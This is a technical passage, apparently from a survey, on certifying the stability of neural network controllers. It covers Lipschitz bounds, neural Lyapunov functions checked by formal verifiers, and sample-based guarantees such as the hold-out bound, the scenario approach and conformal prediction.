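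LipSDP also uses Euclidean distance, whereas the grid theorem adds up the absolute changes in each variable. A Euclidean bound L₂ for a policy with m motor commands becomes √m·L₂ under the theorem's measure. Fazlyab and colleagues omit this factor from their conversion formula when both distances are sums of absolute changes. A 45-degree rotation shows why the factor is necessary. The rotation preserves Euclidean length but turns the vector (1, 0), whose absolute values sum to 1, into one whose absolute values sum to √2.

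LipSDP does not account for biases, the constants a network adds to each neuron's input. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*. If y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), then z is always zero and the true constant is 0, but the product of the weight norms is 1,000,000. LipSDP cannot improve on this bound, because adding a positive bias to the second neuron would make the true constant 1,000,000.

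### Faster and local bounds

LipSDP's matrix inequality grows with the depth of the network. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits it into smaller inequalities that together give the same bound. The ECLipsE algorithms (2024) work through the network one layer at a time, so their running time grows linearly with depth. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's, while a faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, gives looser ones.

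Kuang and colleagues found a way to get part of the improvement with less computation. Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number changes the product of the norms but not the network's output. They searched for the scaling that gives the lowest product for a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits.

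| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 26.78 | Not reported |
| Product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

If these were bounds for a policy with L_v = L_f = 1, replacing the first with the last would shrink a four-variable grid by a factor of 4.4, which easily justifies five minutes of computing.

These bounds hold for every input, but the grid test needs a bound only within a distance τ of each grid point. Over a small cell, many ReLUs stay on or stay off. If no ReLU switches, the network is linear there and its exact Lipschitz constant is the norm of a single matrix. If some do switch, exact methods such as branch-and-bound search through the remaining on/off combinations, which can take exponential time if many switch.

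*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes certified local bounds without that search. The algorithm finds the range of inputs each neuron can receive for points in the cell, then uses it to narrow the range of the neuron's slope. In tests on randomly generated networks, the most accurate version matched or beat LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron, and its running time grew linearly with depth. A less accurate version uses only formulas and is almost instantaneous, which matters when there are thousands of cells.

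The gain from using local bounds depends heavily on the network. One test network had 30 layers and a product bound of 3 × 10¹⁰, but its slope at the chosen input was 0.0015. As the region around that input shrank, the certified local bounds fell close to this slope. This result is weak evidence about trained policies, because the network was almost flat there and trained policies have to react to the state. For a trained digit classifier, the local bounds certified resistance to input changes about six times as large, on average, as those certified by the product bound.

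### Networks with a built-in limit

Another approach limits the constant during training. The simplest method divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, which keeps the product at 1 or below. Other designs use layers whose weights automatically satisfy a semidefinite condition. Kuang and colleagues instead trained networks with a limit on the ordinary product and replaced ReLU with pairs of sines and cosines. They tested these networks on classification tasks but not on control policies, and the networks fitted the data better than four established designs at most of the limits tested.

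Berkenkamp and colleagues' training objective has a similar effect. It penalises L_Δv·τ, which includes L_π, and so discourages policies that react too sharply.

The limit on the policy's Lipschitz constant cannot be arbitrarily low, because the policy must react strongly enough to stabilize an unstable system. In the earlier example x⁺ = 2x + u, suppose the policy does nothing at the target and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Its action can then cancel at most |x| of the doubled state, so the state never gets closer to the target. A small constant allows a small grid, but the policy may then fail to stabilize the system, which would leave nothing to certify.

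### The dynamics cannot be read from samples

None of these methods applies to L_f, because nobody has the formula for the true dynamics. Without noise, the steepest slope between many measured transitions gives only a lower bound on L_f, and the proof needs an upper bound.

Suppose the system and its policy halve x at every step, except in a narrow interval around x = 0.605, where a triangular bump 0.8 high and 0.008 wide is added to the next state. With grid points at every multiple of 0.01, the bump lies entirely between 0.60 and 0.61. Every slope measured at a grid point, or calculated from the values at two neighboring ones, is therefore 0.5, so with v = x² the estimated L_Δv is 2 × 0.5 + 2 = 3. Since τ = 0.005 for this grid, v must fall by more than 3 × 0.005 = 0.015, and it does at every grid point at least 0.15 from the target.

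The test therefore passes outside a small region near the target, but its conclusion is false, because the state x = 0.605 moves to 1.10, outside the region the grid covers. The sides of the bump have a slope of about 200, so the correct L_Δv is over 400 and the required margin is over 2. Since v is at most 1 on the whole interval, the test would have failed everywhere with that margin.

Random sampling could also miss the bump, which takes up 0.4% of the interval between −1 and 1. There is a 67% chance that a hundred random slope measurements would all miss it. The problem gets worse with more variables, because with six variables, a steep region that spans a tenth of each axis fills only a millionth of the volume.

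For the 10-layer network in Scaman and Virmaux's experiments, the steepest slope at the data points was 10.04 and simulated annealing, a randomised search, found only 5.77, while the grid search found 17.1. The first two estimates were far too low, even though the function was fully known and had only two inputs.

Multiplying an estimated Lipschitz constant by a safety factor helps only if something limits how much steeper the function can be away from the sampled points. Noise also causes errors. If two measurements taken 0.001 apart differ by 0.002 because of noise alone, the estimated slope is 2, while the true slope may be zero.

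The norm limit B used for Gaussian processes avoids the need to sample slopes, but if B is too low, both the error bars and L_f may be too small. More data may narrow the error bars further without correcting either mistake.

### Contact and impact

The Lipschitz assumption fails when a small change in the present state can cause a jump in the next one. Berkenkamp and colleagues exclude such systems because a slight change in the policy could drastically change their behaviour. The assumption rules out simple models of walking, grasping and bouncing.

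Suppose a ball falls at 2 metres per second and rebounds at 1 metre per second. If it reaches the floor just before the end of a time step, its velocity at the end of the step is 1 metre per second upwards. If it starts slightly higher, it is still falling at 2 metres per second. The two velocities differ by 3 metres per second however close the starting heights are. The slope is 3,000 for heights a millimetre apart and 3 million for heights a micrometre apart, so no finite L_f exists.

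Real surfaces deform, so the constant is finite but still large. If the rebound takes a millisecond, the same change in velocity is spread over about 2 millimetres of starting height, giving a slope of roughly 1,500. With L_v = L_π = 1, L_Δv would be about 3,000 instead of 3, and a four-variable grid would need about 10¹² times as many points. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel is also a poor fit for a true jump, which has no finite norm under such a kernel.

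A designer can avoid the problem by certifying only states from which no contact can occur in the next step. If the contact surface is known, the designer can instead use separate constants on each side of it and check both outcomes in every cell it crosses. Neither option helps a robot that must find the surface by touch.

### Smaller cells only where necessary

A uniform grid uses the same τ everywhere, although the decrease in v is usually much larger far from the target than close to it. The proof for each state uses only its nearest grid point, so different points can have cells of different sizes. An adaptive program starts with large cells, checks each one with its own τ, and splits those that fail. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggested adaptive grids for systems with more variables but did not use one in their experiment.

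In the example with v = x² and L_Δv = 6, a uniform grid with τ = 0.001 and a perfect model certifies every state more than 0.089 from the target, using about 910 points in that region. Since v falls by 0.75x², a cell around x can have a τ of up to 0.125x². Cells sized this way cover the same states with about 80 points.

Local Lipschitz constants reduce the number of grid points further. The slope of v near x is about 2|x|, compared with a global maximum of 2, so τ can be about 0.11|x| and 22 points are enough. Getting ten times closer to the target takes about 20 more points. A uniform grid with global constants would need 100 times as many points as before, because its τ has to shrink with the square of the distance.

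This saving requires only local knowledge of v. Local bounds on a policy network can reduce the size of the grid further, but a local L_f must be justified separately. A program that uses a smaller L_f wherever the measured dynamics look smooth repeats the error in the bump example.

Adaptive grids also grow exponentially with the number of variables. Halving a six-variable cell along every axis produces 64 new cells. Even if τ could be as large as 0.1 everywhere, covering the six-variable box would take 5 × 10¹⁰ points. A verifier that directly bounds the change in v over a whole region can often use larger cells. Random sampling avoids covering the region but gives a weaker, statistical guarantee.

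## Neural Lyapunov functions checked by a verifier

Berkenkamp and colleagues could use a learned value function as v because their grid test would reject a bad one. The same approach works for any trained function. Training produces a candidate v by trial and error, and a separate program, the verifier, tries to prove that the candidate meets the stability conditions throughout a region.

### A network that is positive by construction

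The level sets of a quadratic v are ellipses, so it can certify only part of a region of attraction that has another shape. Richards and colleagues instead used

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x),

the sum of the squared outputs of a neural network φ. This sum is never negative. It must also be zero only at the target, x = 0, and the structure of the network ensures this. The layers have no biases and never get narrower, and the top block of each weight matrix has the form GᵀG + εI with ε > 0, which maps only the zero vector to zero. The activation, such as tanh, is also zero only at zero. Training can change G freely without affecting this property.

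The structure does not guarantee that v decreases. For example, v = tanh²(x) has the right form, but it increases at every step of the system x⁺ = 1.05x. Richards and colleagues train the network in rounds of four steps to classify states as safe or unsafe.

1. Find the largest level set {v ≤ c} that passes the grid test.
2. Sample states from a somewhat larger level set and simulate each one forward for a fixed number of steps.
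3. Label a state safe if it ends up in the certified level set, since it must then converge to the target.
4. Adjust the network so that v is below a fixed threshold at safe states and above it elsewhere, with a heavy penalty wherever v rises from a safe state.

New weights can break the decrease condition in places where it held before. The grid test therefore runs again in every round, and the certified set sometimes shrinks.

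Richards and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, using a linear controller with limited torque to balance it upright. The network had three layers of 64 tanh units. After 18 rounds of ten training steps each, the certified level set covered most of the true region of attraction, which they estimated by simulating the pendulum from every grid state. An ellipse and a sixth-degree polynomial both covered less. The polynomial came from a method that could not represent the torque limit, so its poor result partly reflects a wrong model of the pendulum. The neural network method still relied on a grid, which limits it to a few state variables.

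### Training against counterexamples

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, replaced the grid with a solver and trained the controller together with v. They work in continuous time, where the decrease condition is v̇ < 0. Here v̇ is the rate at which v changes along a trajectory, which the chain rule gives from the slope of v and the equations of motion. Training minimises the average of

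max(0, −v(x)) + max(0, v̇(x)) + v(0)²

over a set of sampled states. The first two terms penalise states where v is negative or rising, and the last pushes v towards zero at the target.

Even if this average reaches zero, v may still break the conditions between the samples. A program called dReal therefore searches the whole region for a counterexample, a state where v ≤ 0 or v̇ ≥ 0. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which determines whether any values of the variables satisfy a logical formula. If dReal finds a counterexample, the state joins the training data and training resumes. The loop ends when dReal proves that no counterexample exists.

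The loop is not guaranteed to end. If it does not, the controller may still be stable, because a different v might have worked. It helps that Chang and colleagues start with the controller that is optimal for the linearized equations of motion. The controllers they train are almost always linear too.

### The solver's tolerance and the excluded ball

The solver works to a tolerance δ, which Chang and colleagues set to 0.01. It proves either that no counterexample exists or that some state satisfies a slightly loosened version of the formula. If v̇ is −0.001 at some state, the decrease condition holds there, but the solver may still report a counterexample because −0.001 is within 0.01 of zero. The tolerance can therefore make the solver reject a valid function, but not accept an invalid one.

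Near the target, v and v̇ both approach zero, so numerical error becomes large by comparison. Chang and colleagues therefore exclude from the search a small ball around the target, where the squared state variables add up to less than ε. They describe disturbances of this size as physically insignificant. For the pendulum, ε was 0.04, so the ball has a radius of 0.2 and includes a motionless pendulum leaning 11 degrees from upright.

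The verifier does not prove that v falls inside the ball. Let m be the largest value of v in the ball, and suppose the level set {v ≤ m} lies within the checked region. A trajectory from a larger certified level set must eventually enter the ball. If it leaves again, v is at most m as it exits and falls while it is outside, so the state stays in {v ≤ m}. The pendulum therefore ends up near upright, but it could oscillate there forever. A separate stability proof for the linearized system would rule this out if it covered the whole ball.

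Quartz, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observe in *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* that policies trained with standard algorithms often bring a system close to the target and then leave it oscillating. They fit a linear model to data collected near the target and calculate the optimal linear controller for it. Training then penalises any difference between that controller and the slope of the policy at the target. Finally, they subtract the policy's output at the target so that the system can rest there.

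Chang and colleagues tested four systems. The paper prints the times without units, but they are presumably in seconds.

| System | State variables | Radius checked | Radius excluded | Training time | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6,000 | 458 |
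| Hovering ducted-fan aircraft | 6 | Not stated | 0.1 | 1,455 | 51 |

They report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of the linear starting controllers. However, for the last two systems they slightly relaxed the conditions after training converged, because dReal ran into numerical problems. Unlike the solver's tolerance, this relaxation can let an invalid function pass. For example, if it allowed v̇ to be slightly positive, v could rise slowly. dReal therefore proved the full conditions only for the two systems with two variables.

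### Neurons as yes-or-no variables

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, turned the check into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They used networks of leaky ReLU neurons. The ordinary ReLU is a special case and gives simpler formulas. If a neuron's input y is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, its output w satisfies

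w ≥ 0, w ≥ y, w ≤ u·β, w ≤ y − l·(1 − β), with β equal to 0 or 1.

With β = 1 these inequalities force w to equal y, and with β = 0 they force it to be zero. The rest of the network is already linear. If the dynamics, the controller and v all consist of such neurons, a solver can find the largest value of

v(f(x)) − (1 − κ)·v(x)

over a box of states, where κ is the fraction by which v must fall at each step. The value is zero at the target. If the maximum over the box is also zero, v falls by at least that fraction everywhere. A second program checks that v is positive. Because the box includes the target, this method needs no excluded ball.

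If the check fails, the solver returns the state with the worst violation, which makes a useful training example. Dai and colleagues also tried training the networks to reduce this worst violation directly.

Their v is a network's output, shifted to be zero at the target, plus a V-shaped term ‖Rx‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Rx. Without this term, v would probably look like a tilted plane near the target, so it would be negative on one side.

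As with exact Lipschitz constants, the number of on/off combinations can make the search very slow. Forty neurons whose inputs can have either sign give about a trillion combinations, although a good solver rules out most of them without trying each one. The method also requires the dynamics to be a ReLU network, so Dai and colleagues train one to imitate the robot. The proof applies to that network, and it covers the real robot only if the difference between the two has a known limit.

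### Interval bounds for one neuron

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, used the verifier α,β-CROWN. It bounds a network's output over a whole cell of states and can work with the original equations of motion, including sines and cosines.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to calculate such bounds. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, the controller is a single neuron, the next state is x⁺ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x), and v(x) = x. Then x halves at every step, so v falls by exactly 0.5x. For the cell from 0.5 to 1, interval arithmetic gives the following bounds.

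1. ReLU(x) is between 0.5 and 1.
2. The next state is between 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 and 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.
3. The change in v is at most 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

This bound is positive, so the check fails, even though v falls by at least 0.25 throughout the cell. The bound is loose because each operation treats its inputs as independent, which allows x to be 1 in one part of the calculation and 0.5 in another.

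The remedy is branch and bound, which splits failed cells as an adaptive grid does.

| Cell | Upper bound on the change in v | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 | Split |
| 0.75 to 1 | −0.125 | Passes |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 | Split |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | −0.125 | Passes |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | −0.1875 | Passes |

A cell from l to u passes if u is less than 1.5 times l. Cells therefore have to be smaller nearer the target, and a cell that contains the target never passes.

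The verifier α,β-CROWN avoids much of this splitting by keeping its bounds as linear functions of x. In the cell from 0.5 to 1, the neuron is always on, so the verifier can replace ReLU(x) with x, which makes the change exactly −0.5x. This proves the decrease without splitting, and the same argument works for the whole interval from 0 to 1. If a neuron's input y can range from −1 to 1, its output lies between αy and (y + 1)/2 for any α from 0 to 1. The verifier searches for the α that gives the tightest final bound and splits the cell if that bound still doesn't prove the decrease.

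The calculation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle many cells at once. It also needs no separate Lipschitz constant for the network. The number of cells can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

### A larger region from the same function

Earlier methods checked that v falls throughout a box and then took the largest level set that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues require less. In their test, every state x in the box must satisfy one of two conditions:

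- v(x) is at least ρ, so the state is outside the region to be certified, or
- v falls by at least the fraction κ, and the next state is still in the box.

The certified region is the part of the box where v < ρ, and it can reach the box's edges and corners. For two variables that both shrink by 10% per step, with v = x₁² + x₂² and a box from −1 to 1 in each variable, the older approach certifies a circle of area 3.14, while the newer one certifies the whole square, which has area 4.

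The condition on the next state is necessary because the system moves in discrete steps. One step could take the state out of the box to a point where the network's v is low but the verifier has not checked the decrease.

Under the older condition, Yang and colleagues could not train a controller for a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They always found counterexamples in the box, probably because no controller could recover from every state in it.

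They also reduced the computation needed for training. They search for counterexamples by starting from random states and following the gradient towards larger violations, instead of running a solver in every round. This search can miss counterexamples, but the verifier checks the finished networks, so a missed counterexample cannot lead to a false proof. Training also penalises large weights, which makes the final check easier. The verifier then finds the largest ρ that passes by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

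| System | Variables in the check | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum, controller observes only the angle | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor with a six-ray lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours |

In the third and fifth rows the controller cannot observe the full state, so a second network estimates it, and the check must include the estimation errors as extra variables. The boxes also differ in size. For the six-variable quadrotor, the box included positions within 0.75 metres of the target, any tilt up to 90 degrees and speeds up to 4 metres per second. With lidar, the box included height errors only up to 0.1 metres and tilts up to 36 degrees. The certified regions are smaller than these boxes, and the paper plots them but does not give their volumes.

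On networks from an earlier project, α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds for a cart-pole system with four variables, while a mixed-integer verifier took 448 seconds. α,β-CROWN was slower on the two-variable pendulum, taking 11.3 seconds against 7.8, because of its start-up time.

Dai and colleagues also report a controller for a quadrotor moving in three dimensions. As a rigid body, the quadrotor has 12 state variables, more than any system in the table, but their certificate is for a neural network that approximates its dynamics.

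### Progress since 2024

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) addresses the choice of training states. It points out that the region of attraction takes up a vanishing share of a box as the number of variables grows, so nearly all random samples from the box fall outside the region. A ball that touches every side of the box fills 79% of it with two variables, but only 8% with six and 0.2% with ten.

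The method relies on Zubov's theorem about a function that is zero at the target and approaches 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction. For ẋ = −x + x³, which converges to 0 from every start between −1 and 1, this function is v = x². Its rate of change is −2x²(1 − v), which is negative inside the region except at the target and reaches zero at the edge. A network that learns such a function therefore estimates where the region ends. The algorithm uses gradient searches to choose its training states and enlarges the box as the region grows. A second stage refines the controller and v.

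Other work changes the form of the network. In continuous time, v cannot have a local minimum away from the target, because its slope there would be zero, which would make v̇ zero instead of negative. *PolarNet* (2026) proposes networks that have only one minimum.

None of this recent work clearly extends formal proofs to much larger systems. Long and colleagues verified systems with up to six variables. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used dReal to certify a controller for a three-variable system in which an iron ball is held at a chosen height. The stability example in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, has only two variables, and it still checks only states with v between c₁ and c₂, which leaves out the centre. Kushwaha and Biron describe systems with many variables or incomplete observations as the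 main obstacle to scaling methods based on Lyapunov and barrier functions.

### Random disturbances

With random disturbances, even a good controller cannot make v fall every time. Lechner and colleagues introduced neural supermartingales for such systems in 2022. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. The network v must be non-negative, and in every state outside a target region it must satisfy

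E[v(x⁺)] ≤ v(x) − ε

for some fixed ε > 0. The expected number of steps to reach the target region is then at most v(x0)/ε. This is the budget argument for cost Lyapunov functions, with a constraint cost of ε for every step outside the target region.

Suppose x⁺ = 0.5x + w, where the disturbance w is uniformly distributed between −0.3 and 0.3. Take v = x² and let the target region be |x| < 0.5. The expected next value of v is 0.25x² + 0.03, so outside the target region v falls by at least 0.1575 on average. From x = 1, the system takes at most 6.4 steps on average to reach the region. From x = 0.5, v still rises about 8% of the time.

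A verifier has to bound this expectation as well as the network, and the expectation usually has no formula when v is neural. One method is to divide the range of w into cells, find the highest possible v(x⁺) in each, and average these values weighted by each cell's probability. At x = 0.5 the true expected value is 0.0925.

| Cells for w | Upper bound on the expected next v | Proves a decrease from v = 0.25? |
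|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3025 | No |
| 2 | 0.1825 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.1338 | Yes |

The verifier must do such a calculation for every cell of states, so the amount of computation grows with the number of disturbance variables as well as state variables. Disturbances without a maximum size, such as normally distributed ones, need a separate bound on the rare large values.

Later versions also limit the chance of reaching a hazard. If v is at most 1 at the start and at least 20 throughout the hazard, the chance of entering the hazard before reaching the target region is at most 5%. This holds because a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. The bound covers the entire trip, but like the constraint in a CMDP, it allows some trips to enter the hazard.

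### What the proofs assume

All these verifiers need a formula for the dynamics. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* obtains one by fitting a combination of chosen functions to recorded data. The fit matches the true system only if those functions can represent it and the data are accurate enough. Quartz and colleagues train their policy without knowing the equations of motion, but an SMT solver cannot check the policy without some model.

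The certificate also covers only the finished controller. Controllers produced during training may be unstable, and the search for counterexamples looks for states where they fail. This is harmless in simulation, but the loop does not protect a robot that learns on its own hardware. Berkenkamp and colleagues' method addresses that problem by restricting every measurement to a region it has already certified.

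Computers also round numbers, whereas the theorems assume exact arithmetic. dReal's answers allow for a numerical tolerance. A mixed-integer solver or a graphics processor that does not track its rounding errors can in principle accept a condition that fails by a tiny amount. Requiring v to fall by a fixed fraction leaves room for such errors, except close to the target, where that fraction is also tiny.

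Programming errors can matter much more. Yang and colleagues found one in the released code of the earlier mixed-integer verifier. For an aircraft model with six variables, the code should have checked every state whose largest variable was between 0.1 and 1 in absolute value. It applied this test to the smallest variable instead, so it skipped every state in which any variable was within 0.1 of zero. Those states make up 47% of the box and include every state in which the aircraft is level. After the original researchers corrected the code, Yang and colleagues could not get it to finish training on this system.

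Most of the verified controllers are also much smaller than typical reinforcement-learning policies, and researchers trained them specifically to pass the check. The controller for Yang and colleagues' six-variable quadrotor has two layers of eight neurons, with 146 weights and biases in total, and its Lyapunov function v is quadratic. Long and colleagues used the same network sizes for their formal proofs. So these results do not show that a verifier could certify a large policy trained only for reward.

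### Margins for model error

A proof for an imperfect model can still apply to the real system if v falls by more than necessary. Suppose a verifier proves that v falls by at least the fraction κ at every step of the model, and the true next state is always within a distance e of the predicted one. If v has Lipschitz constant L_v, then

v(true next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·v(x) + L_v·e,

so v still falls wherever v(x) is greater than L_v·e/κ. With κ = 0.1, L_v = 2 and e = 0.001, the real system approaches the level set v ≤ 0.02 instead of the target itself. A certified level set with c = 1 remains one that the system cannot leave, as long as e is at most 0.05.

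There is some evidence that such margins are achievable, but it covers only small disturbances. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) computes a region that a six-variable planar quadrotor never leaves, even in a horizontal wind. The wind can change the drone's acceleration by at most 0.003. If the units are metres per second squared, that is about 0.03% of gravity, the same effect as tilting the hovering drone by 0.02 degrees. Real gusts would have a far larger effect, as would an error of a few percent in the drone's mass.

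In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the quadrotor with lidar also recovered from most starting states in the box, including many outside the certified region. This suggests that the controller works from more starting states than the proof covers, but the simulations used the same equations as the proof, so they did not test the effect of model error.

A designer who relies on a robust margin still has to justify e, for example with a Gaussian process's error bars and the assumptions behind them.

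## Certificates from random samples

Unlike the verifiers, a random check needs no formula for the dynamics. It only needs a way to start the real system, or a simulator, in randomly drawn states and record the next state. If v falls in every recorded step, the decrease condition may still fail, but only in a small share of states.

### The hold-out bound

Suppose the policy and v are fixed, and v fails to fall in a share ε of the states, counted in the proportions in which the sampler draws them. One random state misses the violating set with probability 1 − ε, so N independent states all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). If ε were larger than ln(1/β)/N, this probability would be below β. When N samples contain no violation, we can therefore say with confidence 1 − β that

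violating share ≤ ln(1/β)/N.

This is the hold-out bound, named after data held out from training. For a share of 0.001 and a β of one in a million, N is 13.8155/0.001, or 13,816 after rounding up. Increasing the confidence by lowering β to one in a billion raises N only to 20,724 samples, while lowering the share to 0.0001 at the original β raises it to 138,156.

The bound does not depend on the number of state variables, the size of the network or the smoothness of the dynamics. In the earlier example of a narrow bump hidden between grid points, v rises in about 0.25% of the interval. The chance that 13,816 random states would all miss that region is about 1 in 10¹⁵, but they would probably all miss a bump a thousand times narrower.

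The samples have to be new, because a network trained on counterexamples has already adapted to those states, and passing a test on them proves nothing about other states. A training loop that tests up to 100 candidates, each on new samples, needs 18,421 samples per test to keep the total chance of a wrong acceptance at one in a million.

Collecting the samples can be a problem on hardware. At one minute per restart, 13,816 restarts take nearly ten days, and the robot may fall when started in some of the random states.

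### Choosing the certificate with the same samples

*The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) studies optimisation problems with infinitely many constraints, such as one for each state. The approach enforces a random sample of the constraints and then bounds the share of the remaining constraints that the solution violates. One can therefore use the same samples to choose a certificate and to support a guarantee about it.

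To use this for a Lyapunov function, let v(x) = Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(x), where the functions φᵢ are fixed (products of pairs of state variables, for example) and the program chooses the weights wᵢ. A recorded step from x to x⁺ then gives the constraint

Σᵢ wᵢ · [φᵢ(x⁺) − φᵢ(x)] ≤ μ,

which is linear in the weights and in μ. The program minimises μ, with limits on the weights and with v positive away from the target. If the lowest μ is negative, v falls by at least −μ at every sampled state. As with the grid test, the samples must leave out a neighbourhood of the target.

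Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that with d decision variables, the probability of ending up with a violating share above ε is at most

Σᵢ₌₀^(d−1) (N choose i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i).

This is the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. With one decision variable it equals (1 − ε)^N, the same as for a hold-out test.

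At most d of the sampled constraints determine the solution. Removing any other sample leaves the solution unchanged, so the remaining N − d samples act as a hold-out test. Because nobody knows in advance which d samples will matter, an earlier bound multiplied the hold-out probability by the number of ways to choose them. In one of Campi and Garatti's examples, a program with three decision variables finds the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 random points in a plane. Their formula gives a bound of about 1 in 100,000 on the probability that the strip contains less than 99% of the underlying distribution. The earlier formula gives a bound of 48.4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

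For ten decision variables, a share of 0.001 and a β of 1 in 100,000, the approach needs 29,513 samples, while a hold-out test of a finished certificate needs 11,513. The number of samples grows only moderately with the dimension, because a quadratic v has 3 coefficients with two state variables and 21 with six.

### Why the problem has to be convex

In a convex problem, any mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, which limits the number of decisive samples to d. Without convexity, even one decision variable can fit any number of samples.

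Suppose we need to choose θ so that sin(θx) ≤ −0.5 for every x between 0 and 1. Every θ violates this condition on at least a fifth of the interval. But for any finite set of random points, some θ (usually a very large one) satisfies the condition at all of them, because the sine wave can oscillate fast enough to be low at each point. With 13,816 samples and one decision variable, the scenario formula would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the violating share, but the true share is at least 20%.

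A deep network multiplies the weights of successive layers, so its training problem is not convex. No such limit on the decisive samples then applies, and the formula is not valid even if the weights are counted as decision variables. Even when v is linear in its weights, the program is generally not convex if it also adjusts the policy, because the policy changes the next state at which v is evaluated. A designer can avoid this problem by running a hold-out test on the trained network, regardless of how it was trained.

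PAC-Bayes bounds are another option for large networks. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence 1 − β and "approximately" to the tolerated error. The designer fixes a probability distribution over controllers before seeing the data and chooses a second distribution afterwards. The penalty for learning from the data depends on how much the two distributions differ, not on the number of weights. The classic bounds apply to predictions averaged over the second distribution, but a robot runs a single controller. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) therefore uses a version for one controller drawn at random. The paper also requires the controller to be stable. This separate condition is necessary because a bound on expected cost still allows rare unstable runs.

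### Margins from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses fresh samples to set the size of a safety margin. For a Lyapunov function, the score of a state could be v(x⁺) − v(x), which is positive where v rises. Given n calibration states and one new state drawn independently from the same distribution, each of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the new score exceeds all the others with probability at most 1/(n + 1). This bound averages over the draw of the calibration states, so finding that every calibration score is negative does not guarantee that v falls at the new state with probability at least n/(n + 1).

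By this calculation, 999 calibration states are enough for a failure probability of 0.001, compared with 13,816 for the hold-out bound. The conformal guarantee is weaker because it averages over all the calibration sets the sampler might have drawn. For a particular set of 999 states without a violation, the hold-out bound with a β of one in a million allows a violating share of up to 1.4%. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, point out that some conformal methods do give guarantees for the calibration set actually used, similar to those of the scenario approach.

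Several papers apply these methods to learned certificates, with guarantees that still allow a small probability of failure. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) raises the threshold of a learned barrier function by an amount δ, chosen so that a state above the new threshold is unsafe with probability below ε. The shift doesn't change the function's slope, so a controller that relies on the slope can still use the function. *CPED-NCBFs* (2025) uses validation data to set the margin for training a barrier network, because too small a margin can allow violations and too large a margin makes the controller needlessly cautious. *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) checks a Lyapunov function and a barrier function together across a robot's workspace.

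### A small share of states can affect every trajectory

The union bound caps the chance of a violation during a robot's trip by adding up the chances at each step. If each step has a 0.001 chance of landing in a violating state, the bound is 10% over 100 steps and 100% over 1,000 steps, which gives no guarantee. Lowering the bound to 1% over 1,000 steps would require a per-step chance of 0.00001, which takes about 1.4 million samples to certify.

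Even this calculation is valid only if the policy visits states in the same proportions as the sampler. Suppose x halves at every step, the sampler draws x uniformly between −1 and 1, and the decrease condition fails only within 0.001 of the target. The violating share is 0.001, but every trajectory enters that region within ten steps.

More generally, if the policy visits no region more than C times as often as the sampler draws from it, the violating share among visited states is at most Cε. For example, a robot with six state variables might spread its time evenly over a box a tenth as wide as the sampled one along every axis. C is then a million, so a bound of 0.001 for the sampled states gives no useful bound for the visited ones.

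Drawing states from the policy's own trajectories makes C equal to 1, but only until the policy changes. According to *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), a certificate trained only on the replay buffer may fail in states that later policies reach. Its method therefore trains on a mix of recorded states, uniform samples, and states found by searching for violations. The paper also derives a bound that covers the whole region. For a two-joint arm, described by ten variables, the error shrinks only as N to the power −1/12, so halving it takes 4,096 times as many samples. According to the paper, the bound should degrade gracefully with more joints. But if the exponent follows the usual pattern of −1/(q + 2) for q variables, a six-joint arm would have 30 variables, and halving the error would take about 4 billion times as many samples.

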